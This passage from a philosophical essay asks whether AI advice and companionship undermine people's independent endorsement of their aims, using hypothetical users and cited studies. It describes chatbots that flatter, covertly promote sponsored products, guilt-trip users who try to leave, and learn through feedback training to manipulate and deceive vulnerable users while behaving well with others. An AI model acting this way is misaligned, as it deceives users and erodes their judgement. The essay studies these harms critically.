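Every adviser leaves out most of the options, so omission alone can't violate the condition. But Subías-Beltrán and colleagues describe the danger that users come to believe a system's outputs include all the available options. Ruth can ask for more ideas if she knows that she is looking at three out of hundreds. If she thinks the list is complete, or at least fairly chosen, whoever controls it has considerable control over what she will approve of.

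One defence of such guidance is that every choice has to be framed somehow. Koralus replies that many old cities have a layout nobody planned. Similarly, a chatbot has to list hobbies in some order, but nobody has to choose that order with the aim of selling cellos. An accidental omission can still narrow what Ruth considers, but it violates the condition only if the condition covers more than what people do to one another.

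### From opinions to aims

Most of these experiments measured beliefs and opinions, such as views about the death penalty, rather than aims or decisions about how to spend the next ten years. The experiments that came closest to measuring aims measured actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 adults in the UK, who talked with an AI for about seven minutes on average. In the second of two experiments, the conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition.

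However, the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. The effects on opinion were concentrated among people who didn't already support the cause, and the effects on action among those who did. So we can't infer from a large effect on opinions that AI has an equally large effect on aims. It also seems that a system can change what people do without changing what they approve of, as when a chatbot gets Ruth to book a lesson she has been meaning to book for years.

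Pursuing a life aim also takes longer than signing a petition. Ruth's sore fingers and the bill for lessons will give her reasons to reconsider, which may weaken the effect of any single conversation. But people can consult a chatbot every day, and we can't tell from these experiments what a year of daily advice would do.

Opinion scales also don't measure whether people are glad to hold their new opinions. The nearest thing to evidence comes from a writer Bhat and colleagues interviewed, who noticed having drifted from a neutral stance and said, "I was fine with it". The writer added that it was always possible to take the text back. The writer seemed to approve of the change, but without knowing an important part of its history, because the researchers hadn't yet revealed that they had biased the assistant.

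These influences work the same way on life aims, though the sizes of the effects probably differ. People fail to notice false claims, and they consider the ideas in front of them. There is no obvious reason why they would do better when the subject is a career or a hobby.

### Which kinds of guidance violate it?

An open recommendation does not violate the condition. If the chatbot tells Ruth she might like the cello because she enjoys Bach and wants something to do alone, she can see the reasoning and reject it. If she follows the advice without much thought, she is relying on the chatbot's judgement, and Dworkin deliberately did not require people to use their own.

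Accurate argument doesn't violate the condition either, even when extremely effective, because Dworkin counted information and argument among the influences that respect independence. In the best-known early example, Thomas Costello and colleagues showed in 2024 that conversations with an AI could lead people to doubt conspiracy theories they believed. Other experimenters have since used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so changing someone's mind is no evidence of improving her thinking. If the AI makes claims too fast for Ruth to weigh, she needs a chance to review them before her approval counts for much.

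Whether a one-sided selection of true facts violates the condition depends on whether the person knows it is one-sided. If she doesn't, it is a form of rational manipulation. The 2025 experiments with voters provide a contrast. Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In Canada and Poland, the shift averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian magazine. Science in Poland reports that the Canadian effect fell by more than half when the AI could not cite facts and data.

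Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Like the barrister's jury, they could expect it to leave things out, so its one-sidedness alone did not make their conclusions someone else's. The AI also made some false claims, more of them for right-leaning candidates, but that is a separate problem. The same arguments from a supposedly neutral adviser would violate the condition if they led someone to approve of an aim. People seem to use what they know about a source's leanings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased.

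False claims violate the condition when the person's approval depends on them and she heard them because someone was steering her. This includes false claims from systems that choose replies for their persuasive effect with little regard for truth. As with the aunt's story, Ruth's approval no longer depends on the claim if she learns the truth and is still glad, for other reasons, that she wants to play.

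A hidden identity can work like a false claim. In an experiment that became public in 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Over about four months, The Decoder reports, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 of the awards that users give for changing their view. The university said it would not publish the results. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A survivor's testimony is evidence in a way that a language model's invention is not, so anyone who changed their mind because of the invented testimony relied on a false premise. If a comment contained only an argument that would have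 been just as good from anybody, the false identity was still dishonest but didn't make the reader's conclusion less her own.

Hidden purposes are likely to be more common, because companies can make money from them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a real catalogue, after secretly and randomly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4 per cent of people using a search engine that moved those books up the results, and by 61.2 per cent of people using a chatbot that was told to promote them. When the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing, the figure fell to 40.7 per cent, but people were even worse at identifying the promoted books.

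Participants could then keep their book or trade it for a dollar, and about a third kept the book. After learning which books were sponsored, they could choose again, and the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points among people the chatbot had tried to persuade. This resembles Christman's test, because most of the people who had kept their book still accepted the result once they knew its history. But preferring a novel to a dollar is a weak endorsement, and nobody could swap the book for one the chatbot had passed over.

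A hidden purpose therefore violates the condition if knowing about it would have changed what the person made of the advice. Ruth, for example, would have seen the chatbot's suggestion differently if she had known that a cello maker paid for it. Disclosure may not be enough. When Salvi and colleagues warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5 per cent still chose one, which was not a statistically significant drop. Some may have taken the label into account and liked the book anyway, in which case their approval was their own. But many could not identify the promoted books afterwards, even with the labels. A label on the cello suggestion would help Ruth only if she noticed it, understood it, and could look at hobbies the cello maker hadn't paid for.

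## Does AI guidance of what people approve of in themselves violate it?

Ruth would now rather practise the cello on Sundays than visit her elderly mother, but she is uneasy about wanting this. Suppose she talks it over with a chatbot and the unease disappears. She still wants the same thing, and only her opinion of that desire has changed. Dworkin's condition applies directly to this kind of change.

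A chatbot could remove the unease by telling Ruth that her dedication is admirable, or by declaring that her sense of duty is only guilt and that she should put herself first. She could come to think such things through with the chatbot and stop raising them with her sister. It could also be warm when she chooses the cello and sound hurt when she doesn't.

Many young people now use AI in ways that allow this kind of influence. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. Some of that advice was presumably about trivial matters, such as what to cook. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so for most of them AI was one influence among several.

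### Praise

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 AI models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions about 47 per cent more than the humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

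Two experiments tested how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 participants read about a quarrel, imagined being the person at fault, and saw either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the human verdict. The flattered group rated themselves about 62 per cent more in the right. In the second, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those with the flattering chatbot felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

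Feeling in the right about one's own conduct is much closer to reflective endorsement than the political opinions that most persuasion experiments measure. However, Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with replies that withheld approval, so some of the difference may come from those replies lowering people's confidence in themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Over three weeks, people with a flattering chatbot became more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. Nor did they rate themselves more favourably against the average person. Flattery may therefore do more to protect people's good opinion of themselves than to create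 it. That would still matter to Ruth, because her unease might have led her to reconsider Sundays.

Dworkin's list of improper influences doesn't clearly include flattery. Flattery need not be deceptive, because a reply such as "You did what is right for you", an example from Cheng and colleagues, makes no claim that anyone could check. People can also notice it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic about 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than the others. But recognising flattery may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label, and found that the labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. Colburn's test rejects influences that work only while people don't know about them, so it would probably not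 rule out flattery.

The best argument against flattery is that it withholds relevant information. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view. Ruth already knows about her mother, but she may need to know how the chatbot gives out praise. If it would have praised her just as much for giving up the cello to visit her mother, its praise can't help her decide which to do. The cello dealer's success stories had the same defect.

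So if Ruth takes the praise as a judgement on her case, and her approval depends on it, the approval fails Dworkin's condition. If she knows the chatbot praises everyone and still feels better about her Sundays, she isn't missing any relevant fact about the praise. Dworkin would then have to show that the praise had weakened her ability to judge herself, and feeling encouraged is not enough to show that.

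### Verdicts on her values

A chatbot can also tell people what they ought to care about. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It defines a value judgement as distorted if it is "inauthentic" to the person's own values. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a job who starts to give weight to titles and pay, although she really values creative fulfilment.

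Conversations seldom reveal what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues counted conversations with the *potential* for distortion, meaning that the user handed moral judgement to the AI. Another AI model graded each conversation on four levels:

- **None:** the AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives.
- **Mild:** the user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion but keeps the final say.
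- **Moderate:** the AI becomes the judge of right and wrong, as when a user writes "tell me if I'm a good person".
- **Severe:** the user systematically hands over moral judgement, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance".

About one conversation in 70 was mild, one in 210 moderate and one in 2,100 severe. These rates are rough. The model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale the two could still often differ.

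They also include more than guidance of endorsement. In the 7,883 moderate or severe conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined more closely, the most common verdicts were about other people, such as a partner whom Claude called "toxic" or "narcissistic". Verdicts on whether the user had acted rightly came next, and those on the user's worth were less common. A verdict on someone else can still change what a person approves of in herself. For example, a woman who hears that her husband is a narcissist may stop feeling guilty about wanting to leave.

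Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely argued with them. Anthropic emphasises that Claude was not pushing users in a certain direction and that they were "voluntarily ceding" their agency. Ceding it voluntarily would be a loss of substantive independence, but Dworkin does not require substantive independence, and Agnes gave up far more of it when she took her vow of obedience.

But Agnes spent two years finding out what she was agreeing to. Someone who asks a chatbot at midnight whether she is a bad daughter may not have decided to defer to anybody. She assumes that the answer she gets is well founded, although the chatbot has heard only her side. If it replies with complete confidence, it gives her a false impression of how much it can know, and her approval may depend on that impression. Her approval would be open to the same objection as Ruth's pride in her supposedly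 musical grandmother. If the chatbot instead gives its reasons and admits that her mother might describe things differently, it does not violate the condition, even if she accepts its verdict at once.

Sharma and colleagues' definition also differs from Dworkin's because it compares a judgement with the values a person already has, however she got them. Suppose the subservient wife asks whether it is selfish to want a job. A chatbot that tells her it isn't may be substituting its own values for hers, which Sharma and colleagues consider a risk even when the advice is meant to help. Dworkin would first ask whether her upbringing had left her able to question her values, and whether the chatbot had made her more able to. If Ruth asks about the gladness that the hypnotist implanted, a chatbot that approves of it leaves her present values unchanged.

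Sharma and colleagues found no case in the December sample where a distorted value judgement had demonstrably occurred. They looked for signs such as regret within the same conversation, and they warn that people may regret things later or never notice. This limitation is especially serious for Dworkin's condition, because someone who has fully adopted the chatbot's standards judges her choices by those standards and finds nothing to regret. The more completely a chatbot changes what she approves of, the less evidence of this kind there will be.

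A thumbs-up also can't show that an approval is the user's own, because users who never discover the influence have no reason to complain about it. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average only where there were signs that a value judgement or an action had actually been distorted. Sharma and colleagues attribute this drop to the regret that such signs often include.

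### The usual place to reflect

Ruth used to take questions like this to her sister, who is blunt. She may now prefer the chatbot because it is available at midnight and never sounds impatient. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports on an October 2026 poll by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank. More than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family.

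The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues shows how flattery might encourage the habit. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People in the flattering group became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family, with a gap 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70).

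These effects are small, and the flattered group spent no less time with other people. But in another of the experiments, with 592 participants, a single flattering conversation made people feel more strongly that they had already talked their problem through enough. If Ruth feels this way after ten minutes of praise, she may never hear what her sister thinks. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this is the main long-term risk of sycophantic AI, because it could weaken the relationships that would otherwise correct its influence.

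None of this is on Dworkin's list. Finding a chatbot easier to talk to than her sister doesn't mean Ruth is being deceived or manipulated. Under his general standard, the habit would violate procedural independence if it subverted her reflective faculties. Those faculties seem intact if she could still ring her sister and follow an argument against herself.

Joshua Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people who hand their decisions to AI will lose skills such as critical thinking, even if the AI always acts in their interests. This loss would violate the capacity version of Dworkin's theory more clearly than his full formula. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in intellectual humility between the flattering and neutral groups. This is mild evidence against rapid decay, but abilities that take years to acquire may take longer than three weeks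 to lose.

Habitual use of a chatbot for reflection therefore doesn't violate the condition by itself. But it makes other violations harder to correct, because people who reflect only with a chatbot have fewer chances to hear someone contradict a lie like the aunt's.

### Warmth, guilt and saying goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and some respond manipulatively when the user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes a test of six such apps. The researchers had a GPT model play the user, let each conversation run for four replies, and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 1,200 responses and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. One type hinted at a benefit or reward for staying, and another implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot emotionally.

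A message that keeps someone talking for five more minutes changes what she does, but she may be as sure as ever that she ought to go to bed. This test can't show whether such messages change what people think of themselves, because a machine played the users. They could do so by repetition, which is how the friend who wanted a duet partner trained Ruth to feel ashamed. If a companion sounds abandoned every time Ruth leaves it to visit her mother, she may still want to go but come to see that wish as coldness and think less of herself for it.

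This is the clearest violation among the influences considered here. Manipulation is on Dworkin's list, and most definitions of manipulation include guilt trips, though the one based on hidden influence does not. If the chatbot has no feelings, the message is also deceptive, and Ruth's guilt depends on a false belief about the effect of her leaving.

The number of people open to such pressure is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues found severe emotional attachment in roughly one in 1,200 conversations with Claude, but Claude is a general assistant, and such attachment is presumably more common on companion apps. Gault reports that in the Gallup study, almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12 per cent in Poland. Young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. The survey doesn't show whether loneliness led them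 to AI or AI made them lonelier, but in either case the people who hear such pleas may be those who find them hardest to ignore.

### Training on users' approval

A chatbot can learn to flatter or manipulate people without anyone designing it to. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give the kinds of replies that have earned high scores, so if users give the scores, the model learns to say whatever pleases them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained this way on simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

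This makes the influence hard to discover. If Ruth's sister tried the same chatbot to see what Ruth was hearing, she might get sensible, balanced advice and conclude that nothing was wrong.

Commercial training is more complicated than these simulations and may not have the same result. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are expected to like them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select one. The selected replies took over the user's judgement about as much as the average reply did, so the model neither strongly rewarded the behaviour nor discouraged it. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Companies still have a commercial reason to tolerate some of it. When Ibrahim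 and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6 per cent most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. These people were more likely than the others to say that the chatbot they chose understood them best.

A system trained on approval may have no intentions, which makes it hard to fit into several accounts of improper influence. Under Noggle's definition, a manipulator must believe that the attitude he is encouraging is faulty. Taylor's condition requires an agent who wants a particular decision, whereas this training rewards the system for Ruth's thumbs-up, however she spends her Sundays. If Dworkin's condition covers only what people do to one another, it applies to the developers at most, and only if they knew or should have known what their training would reward.

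Klenk's account fits better because it treats careless influence as manipulation, and the training selects replies for their effect on users' ratings, whether or not they help users see their reasons. Dworkin's general standard also fits better, because it doesn't require anyone to be at fault. We can ask whether the replies left Ruth less able to judge herself. But this broad reading also covers the customs that formed the subservient wife.

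A smaller extension might be enough. We could say that a process steers someone if it selects what she hears by how she is likely to react, whether the selection is made by a person or a training method. This covers a chatbot that has learned which users respond to flattery. It leaves out most customs, since villagers don't usually change their idea of a good wife to suit each listener. This definition would still have to exclude a good teacher, who also watches how her pupils react. She differs in that she is checking whether they understand, whereas training on approval requires only signs that users are pleased.

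### Friends, therapists and teachers

Other people do much to shape what we approve of in ourselves. A teacher's praise makes a child proud of careful work long before she can explain why care matters. Therapists help patients stop despising themselves. In Ibrahim and colleagues' survey of 228 people, participants valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from AI. Such support is part of friendship, and it would be absurd to call all of it interference.

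Friends may also be nearly as flattering as chatbots. The human advice that Cheng and colleagues used for comparison came from strangers, in newspaper-style advice columns and popular Reddit comments. Ruth's friends would probably be kinder to her than Reddit commenters, and some would take her side without asking what her mother thinks.

This shows that the condition can't depend on whether the influence is human. A friend who praised everything Ruth did to keep her as a friend would be open to the same objection as the chatbot. Most friends praise less consistently. They remember what Ruth said last month, they sometimes lose patience, and one of them may also be fond of her mother. Ruth can learn something from their praise because they might not have given it.

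AI can also improve reflection, which Dworkin's standard explicitly allows. People who discussed their quarrels with Cheng and colleagues' less flattering chatbot were more willing to make amends than people who used the flattering one, perhaps because the less flattering one more often mentioned the other person's point of view. A chatbot could ask Ruth what her mother gets from the visits, and whether she would still feel uneasy if she went every other week. She might conclude that she is right to practise on Sundays. Her approval would then be at least as independent as if she had talked to her sister, and probably better informed than if she had thought it over alone.

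Even this kind of help isn't neutral. Sharma and colleagues think people must discover their values for themselves, and they cite the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. A chatbot built on that view might answer every moral question by asking what feels right to the user. After a year of this, Ruth could come to believe that what feels right to her settles the matter, a standard that Agnes's abbess would reject. The chatbot wouldn't have deceived her, and she could question the standard if she heard a different one, which her mother could probably offer if Ruth visited her on Sunday.

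## What if one AI system supplies both the aims and the endorsement?

Petra is fifty-three and lost her paid work when the agency she translated instruction manuals for closed, but she has enough money to live on. She asks an AI guide for a project to fill the next twenty years, and after some months of conversation she is choosing between two. One is to translate a nine-hundred-page Hungarian novel that has never appeared in English. The other is to keep a garden, with long lunches and plenty of sleep. The guide suggested both and also helped her work out what a good life would be.

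Ruth was better placed than Petra because she could judge a chatbot's suggestion of the cello by standards she already had, and the other chatbot, which praised her Sunday practice, had not given her the wish to practise. If one system supplies both Petra's plan and her standards, we should expect the plan to meet them.

Economists writing about a future in which AI could do much of today's paid work have noticed this difficulty. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped induce. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, holds that satisfying an induced preference is not equivalent, for a person's welfare, to satisfying one she formed herself. Perrier's claim seems wrong when put so generally, since Joan's parents helped induce her love of Bach and she is no worse off for it. It matters how the guide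 induced the want, and we can't learn that from the fact that Petra is satisfied.

### One score, two histories

Suppose Petra marks each project out of ten for achievement and for comfort. The novel gets 8 for achievement and 3 for comfort, and the garden gets 3 and 8. At first she cares more about achievement, so she weights it at 0.7 and comfort at 0.3. After a year with the guide, the weights are the other way round.

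| Project | Score with starting weights | Score with reversed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (8, 3) | 5.6 + 0.9 = 6.5 | 2.4 + 2.1 = 4.5 |
| Garden (3, 8) | 2.1 + 2.4 = 4.5 | 0.9 + 5.6 = 6.5 |

Petra still thinks the novel would be the greater achievement and the garden the greater comfort, and only the weights she gives to achievement and comfort have changed. If *w* is the weight she gives to achievement, the novel leads by 10*w* − 5 points, so the order changes when *w* crosses one half. For someone who started at 0.52, a small change in weight would be enough to reverse the order.

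The guide could also have led her to choose the garden by changing her marks. Falsely telling her that few people read translated novels might cut the novel's mark for achievement from 8 to 5. With her old weights, the novel would then score 4.4, just behind the garden's 4.5. She would choose the garden, but she would rate it at only 4.5. By changing her weights instead, the guide leaves her as pleased with the garden as she would have been with the novel.

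The guide could lead Petra to reverse her weights in many ways. It might ask what she enjoyed about her working life. She rereads her old diaries, finds that she was happiest in the weeks when nothing was due, and concludes that she has been overrating achievement since school. Or it might answer warmly whenever she mentions the garden and flatly whenever she mentions the novel, until ambition begins to seem a little vulgar to her. In both cases she ends up with the same weights, the same score of 6.5 and the same hearty approval.

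Petra's approval is evidence of good guidance only if good guidance was more likely than trickery to produce it. Suppose good guidance and trickery would each lead people like her to approve nine times out of ten. Her approval then doesn't change the odds that she was tricked. Real tricks presumably fail more often than that, so her approval may count for something, but it counts for less the more skilful the guide is. To find out whether the guide tricked her, we have to look at what it did.

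### Which Petra should judge the guide?

Computer scientists face the same problem when they decide what an AI system should aim for. They usually give the system one fixed reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the reward function change. Their model gives a person a separate reward function for each "cognitive state" she can be in, which includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. The system's actions can move her from one state to another. Petra's two sets of weights would be two such states. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have, and Petra's clearly is.

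In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He now rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once converted, he rates being shown them at 100. If we score each step by what Bob wants at that step, three steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while three steps of leaving him alone score 30, so a system that maximises the total will convert him. If we score every step by what Bob wants at the end, a single step is enough to favour converting him, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. Carroll and colleagues describe this second standard as "carte blanche" for influence. They think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles it, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

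Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that because AI systems inevitably shape people's preferences, designers should govern how those preferences develop instead of treating them as fixed targets. Under reflective endorsement, one of their five constraints, the whole course of events is nevertheless assessed by the person's preferences at the end. Her dissatisfaction must stay below a set limit, and it is high if she would judge that some readily available alternative would have been better.

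A natural measure of Petra's dissatisfaction is how much more she values the better alternative than her current project. If she is working on the garden and still has her old weights, her dissatisfaction is 2. The guide can reduce it to 0 by helping her return to the novel or by reversing her weights. By the standard of reflective endorsement, these two methods are equally good.

Kanwal and Tran also require epistemic integrity, which forbids a system to increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences. This would exclude the false story about readers, but it doesn't cover moral disagreement, and a guide that speaks enthusiastically about gardens but not about novels need not cause any factual error. A third constraint limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, from passing wants to lasting values. It would do little to stop a thorough guide, which would turn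 Petra against achievement at every layer and leave her with less conflict than before.

Kanwal and Tran also propose to bound influence by comparing a person's preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They describe one of the bounds as a limit on the speed of change, but their definition limits how far her preferences may be from the baseline at any time, so a guide can't get around it by moving her slowly. Moving Petra's weight on achievement from 0.7 to 0.3 is a shift of 0.4 whether the guide uses an argument or a trick, so a bound must either permit both or prevent both. Kanwal and Tran leave the bounds and the baseline open, and acknowledge that choosing them requires moral commitments.

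Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find fault with all of them. For example, scoring everything by Petra's starting weights would remove the guide's reward for tricking her into choosing the garden. But if a sound argument had changed her mind, the guide would still try to get her to translate the novel, and might try to change her mind back.

Their most cautious proposal permits a system to act only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as leaving her alone. Whether the guide may lead Petra to the garden then depends on what she would have done by herself. If she would have translated the novel anyway, the guide may not, because her old weights rate the garden 2 points lower. Carroll and colleagues admit that doing nothing may often be the only course that qualifies. If she would instead have drifted into watching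 television, the comparison changes. Television gets 2 for achievement and 5 for comfort, which comes to 2.9 with her old weights and 4.1 with the reversed ones. Both projects score higher than that with either set of weights, so the guide may lead her to the garden, even by a trick, unless one of her possible reward functions marks down the trick itself.

A further example suggests that no general formula of this kind will work. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob, yet most people would object to converting Bob, and many would approve of nudging Diana. Their model includes the fact that the system changed each of them, but not whether it did so by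 giving reasons or by some other means, which is what Dworkin's condition is about.

### Five versions of the guide

How we judge Petra's approval should therefore depend on what the guide does. In all five versions below, she ends up in the garden with reversed weights and is glad of it. When the guide lies, hides its purpose or selects facts, it does so because its company has told it to encourage undemanding lives, since the company earns more from people who stay at home and talk to the guide.

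The lying guide cites a nonexistent study in which most people who began a large project after fifty regretted it. The guide with a hidden purpose gives Petra a good argument for taking life more easily but doesn't tell her about the company's interest. The selective guide tells her true stories about translators whom a long book made miserable, and none about those it made happy. The honest guide has no instruction to steer her and answers her questions fairly, but for five years she talks to nobody else about how to live. In the last version, Petra asks the guide at the start to make her care less about achievement.

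| What happens | Dworkin's full formula | Hidden influence | Taylor | Christman (2009) | Mele |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guide lies | Fails | Fails | Fails | Depends on her reaction to the truth | Fails |
| It hides its purpose | Passes if the argument stands by itself | Fails | Unclear | Probably passes | Passes |
| It selects true facts | Fails | Fails | Fails | Depends on her reaction to the truth | Unclear |
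| It is honest but her only adviser | Unclear | Passes if she notices the influence | Passes | Probably passes | Passes |
| She asked to be changed | Passes | Unclear | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Petra could pass either test and still lack autonomy for some other reason, because Taylor offers only a necessary condition for autonomy and the hidden-influence account defines manipulation rather than autonomy.

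Christman is the exception in the case of the lie because his test depends on how Petra would feel about her new values if she knew where they came from. If she cares less about achievement only because of the imaginary study, she would probably want her old weights back. But if she has come to despise ambition, she may say that the guide did her a favour. Under Mele's theory, Petra, like Ruth after her aunt's lie, fails only the separate requirement that people be able to deliberate in an informed way.

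The tests disagree most about the hidden purpose. On the hidden-influence account, the guide manipulates Petra even though its argument is good, just as the friends who circulated accurate articles about calories manipulated the martini drinker. Petra passes Dworkin's test because he counted argument among the influences that respect independence, and this argument would be as good if it came from her sister. Taylor's verdict is unclear. Petra knows that the guide gave her the argument but not why, and his awareness clause doesn't settle whether that is enough. Dworkin's verdict seems best. Petra has a complaint against the company, but her conclusion rests on reasons she has examined. If she had instead followed the guide's recommendation because she thought it had no stake, the missing fact would be relevant and she would fail.

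That is also why the selective guide is worse. Telling Petra about the company's interest would make her wary, but it would not give her the stories about happy translators. Dworkin's example of withholding relevant information covers this directly. Mele's requirement is harder to apply, because everything she has heard is true. She is clearly misinformed if she concludes that most translators of long books are miserable. If she concludes only that some are, she has no false belief, but she has still considered her future using evidence that someone else selected.

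### An honest guide and nobody else

People may come to rely on one adviser without deciding to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers assigned people to a month of daily conversations with an AI. The share who preferred an AI for discussing personal matters rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among those assigned to talk about such matters, and went from 20.2 to 19.0 per cent among those assigned to other topics. This change in preference doesn't show that people stopped talking to their friends, but the effect could be larger over five years than over a month.

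Petra passes almost every test in this version because nobody has deceived or steered her. She might fail on the hidden-influence account if the change was so gradual that she never noticed it. She probably passes Christman's test too, but she looks back on the five years using standards she learned during them.

Dworkin's wording doesn't settle whether this case violates procedural independence. None of the influences he names is present, but a person's reflective faculties may suffer if only the AI system ever exercises them. Vice argues that the reflection Dworkin requires depends on social conditions he hardly discusses, including critical debate and other people's sympathy. Koralus has a more specific concern, that because people partly discover what they value by making decisions, a system that helps with all their decisions may narrow the criteria they use, including their criteria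 for whether to keep using it.

We could ask whether Petra can accept her new weights by standards that didn't come from the guide. She started using it at fifty-three, after a lifetime of other people's influence, and she can probably still remember why finishing something difficult used to matter to her. If she understands her old reasons and now finds them weaker, it would be hard to deny that the change is hers. Someone who started using such a guide at eight might have no older standards to consult. Her approval could be just as sincere, but neither she nor anyone else could check it this way.

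### Asking to be changed

Petra might instead have told the guide that she has never been able to rest and would like to be someone who can. She might have asked it to praise idleness, to be unimpressed by the novel, and to keep going if she argued.

Dworkin used Odysseus, who is tied up on his own orders, to show that autonomy differs from liberty. Petra also ordered the guide's influence herself, so she passes most of the tests. Mele's exemption for people who bind themselves covers the guide's coolness about the novel. She meets Taylor's condition because she knows how the guide is affecting her. It is less clear whether she passes under the hidden-influence account, because on any given afternoon she can't tell whether the guide is praising her tomatoes on their merits.

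Still, her request goes further than Odysseus's. He asked his crew to restrain him, and afterwards he could judge what they did by the values he had when he gave the order. Petra wants the guide to change the values by which she will judge it. A closer parallel would be an Odysseus who asked his crew to make him stop caring about Ithaca. Her later gratitude therefore adds almost nothing to the case for what the guide did, which depends on her original request. If the guide had spent the spring telling her that ambition was an illness, a request she made in June would need the same scrutiny as any other result of its influence.

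A user may also change her mind about what she wants the assistant to do. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her some. They think it may be unclear whether the assistant should obey her earlier request or her later one. Their model can represent a wish to be changed only indirectly, and they suggest extending it so that people can evaluate the change itself.

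Odysseus's crew had an easier decision because he had told them exactly what would corrupt his later orders, and they could untie him once they had passed the island. If Petra says in October that she misses the novel, no such influence explains it, and she may have learned something about herself. A request like hers should therefore have an end date, and she should be able to cancel it earlier, perhaps after waiting a week. Without these limits, the guide would keep holding her to what she wanted in June, even if she had changed her mind.

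### What could restore her independence?

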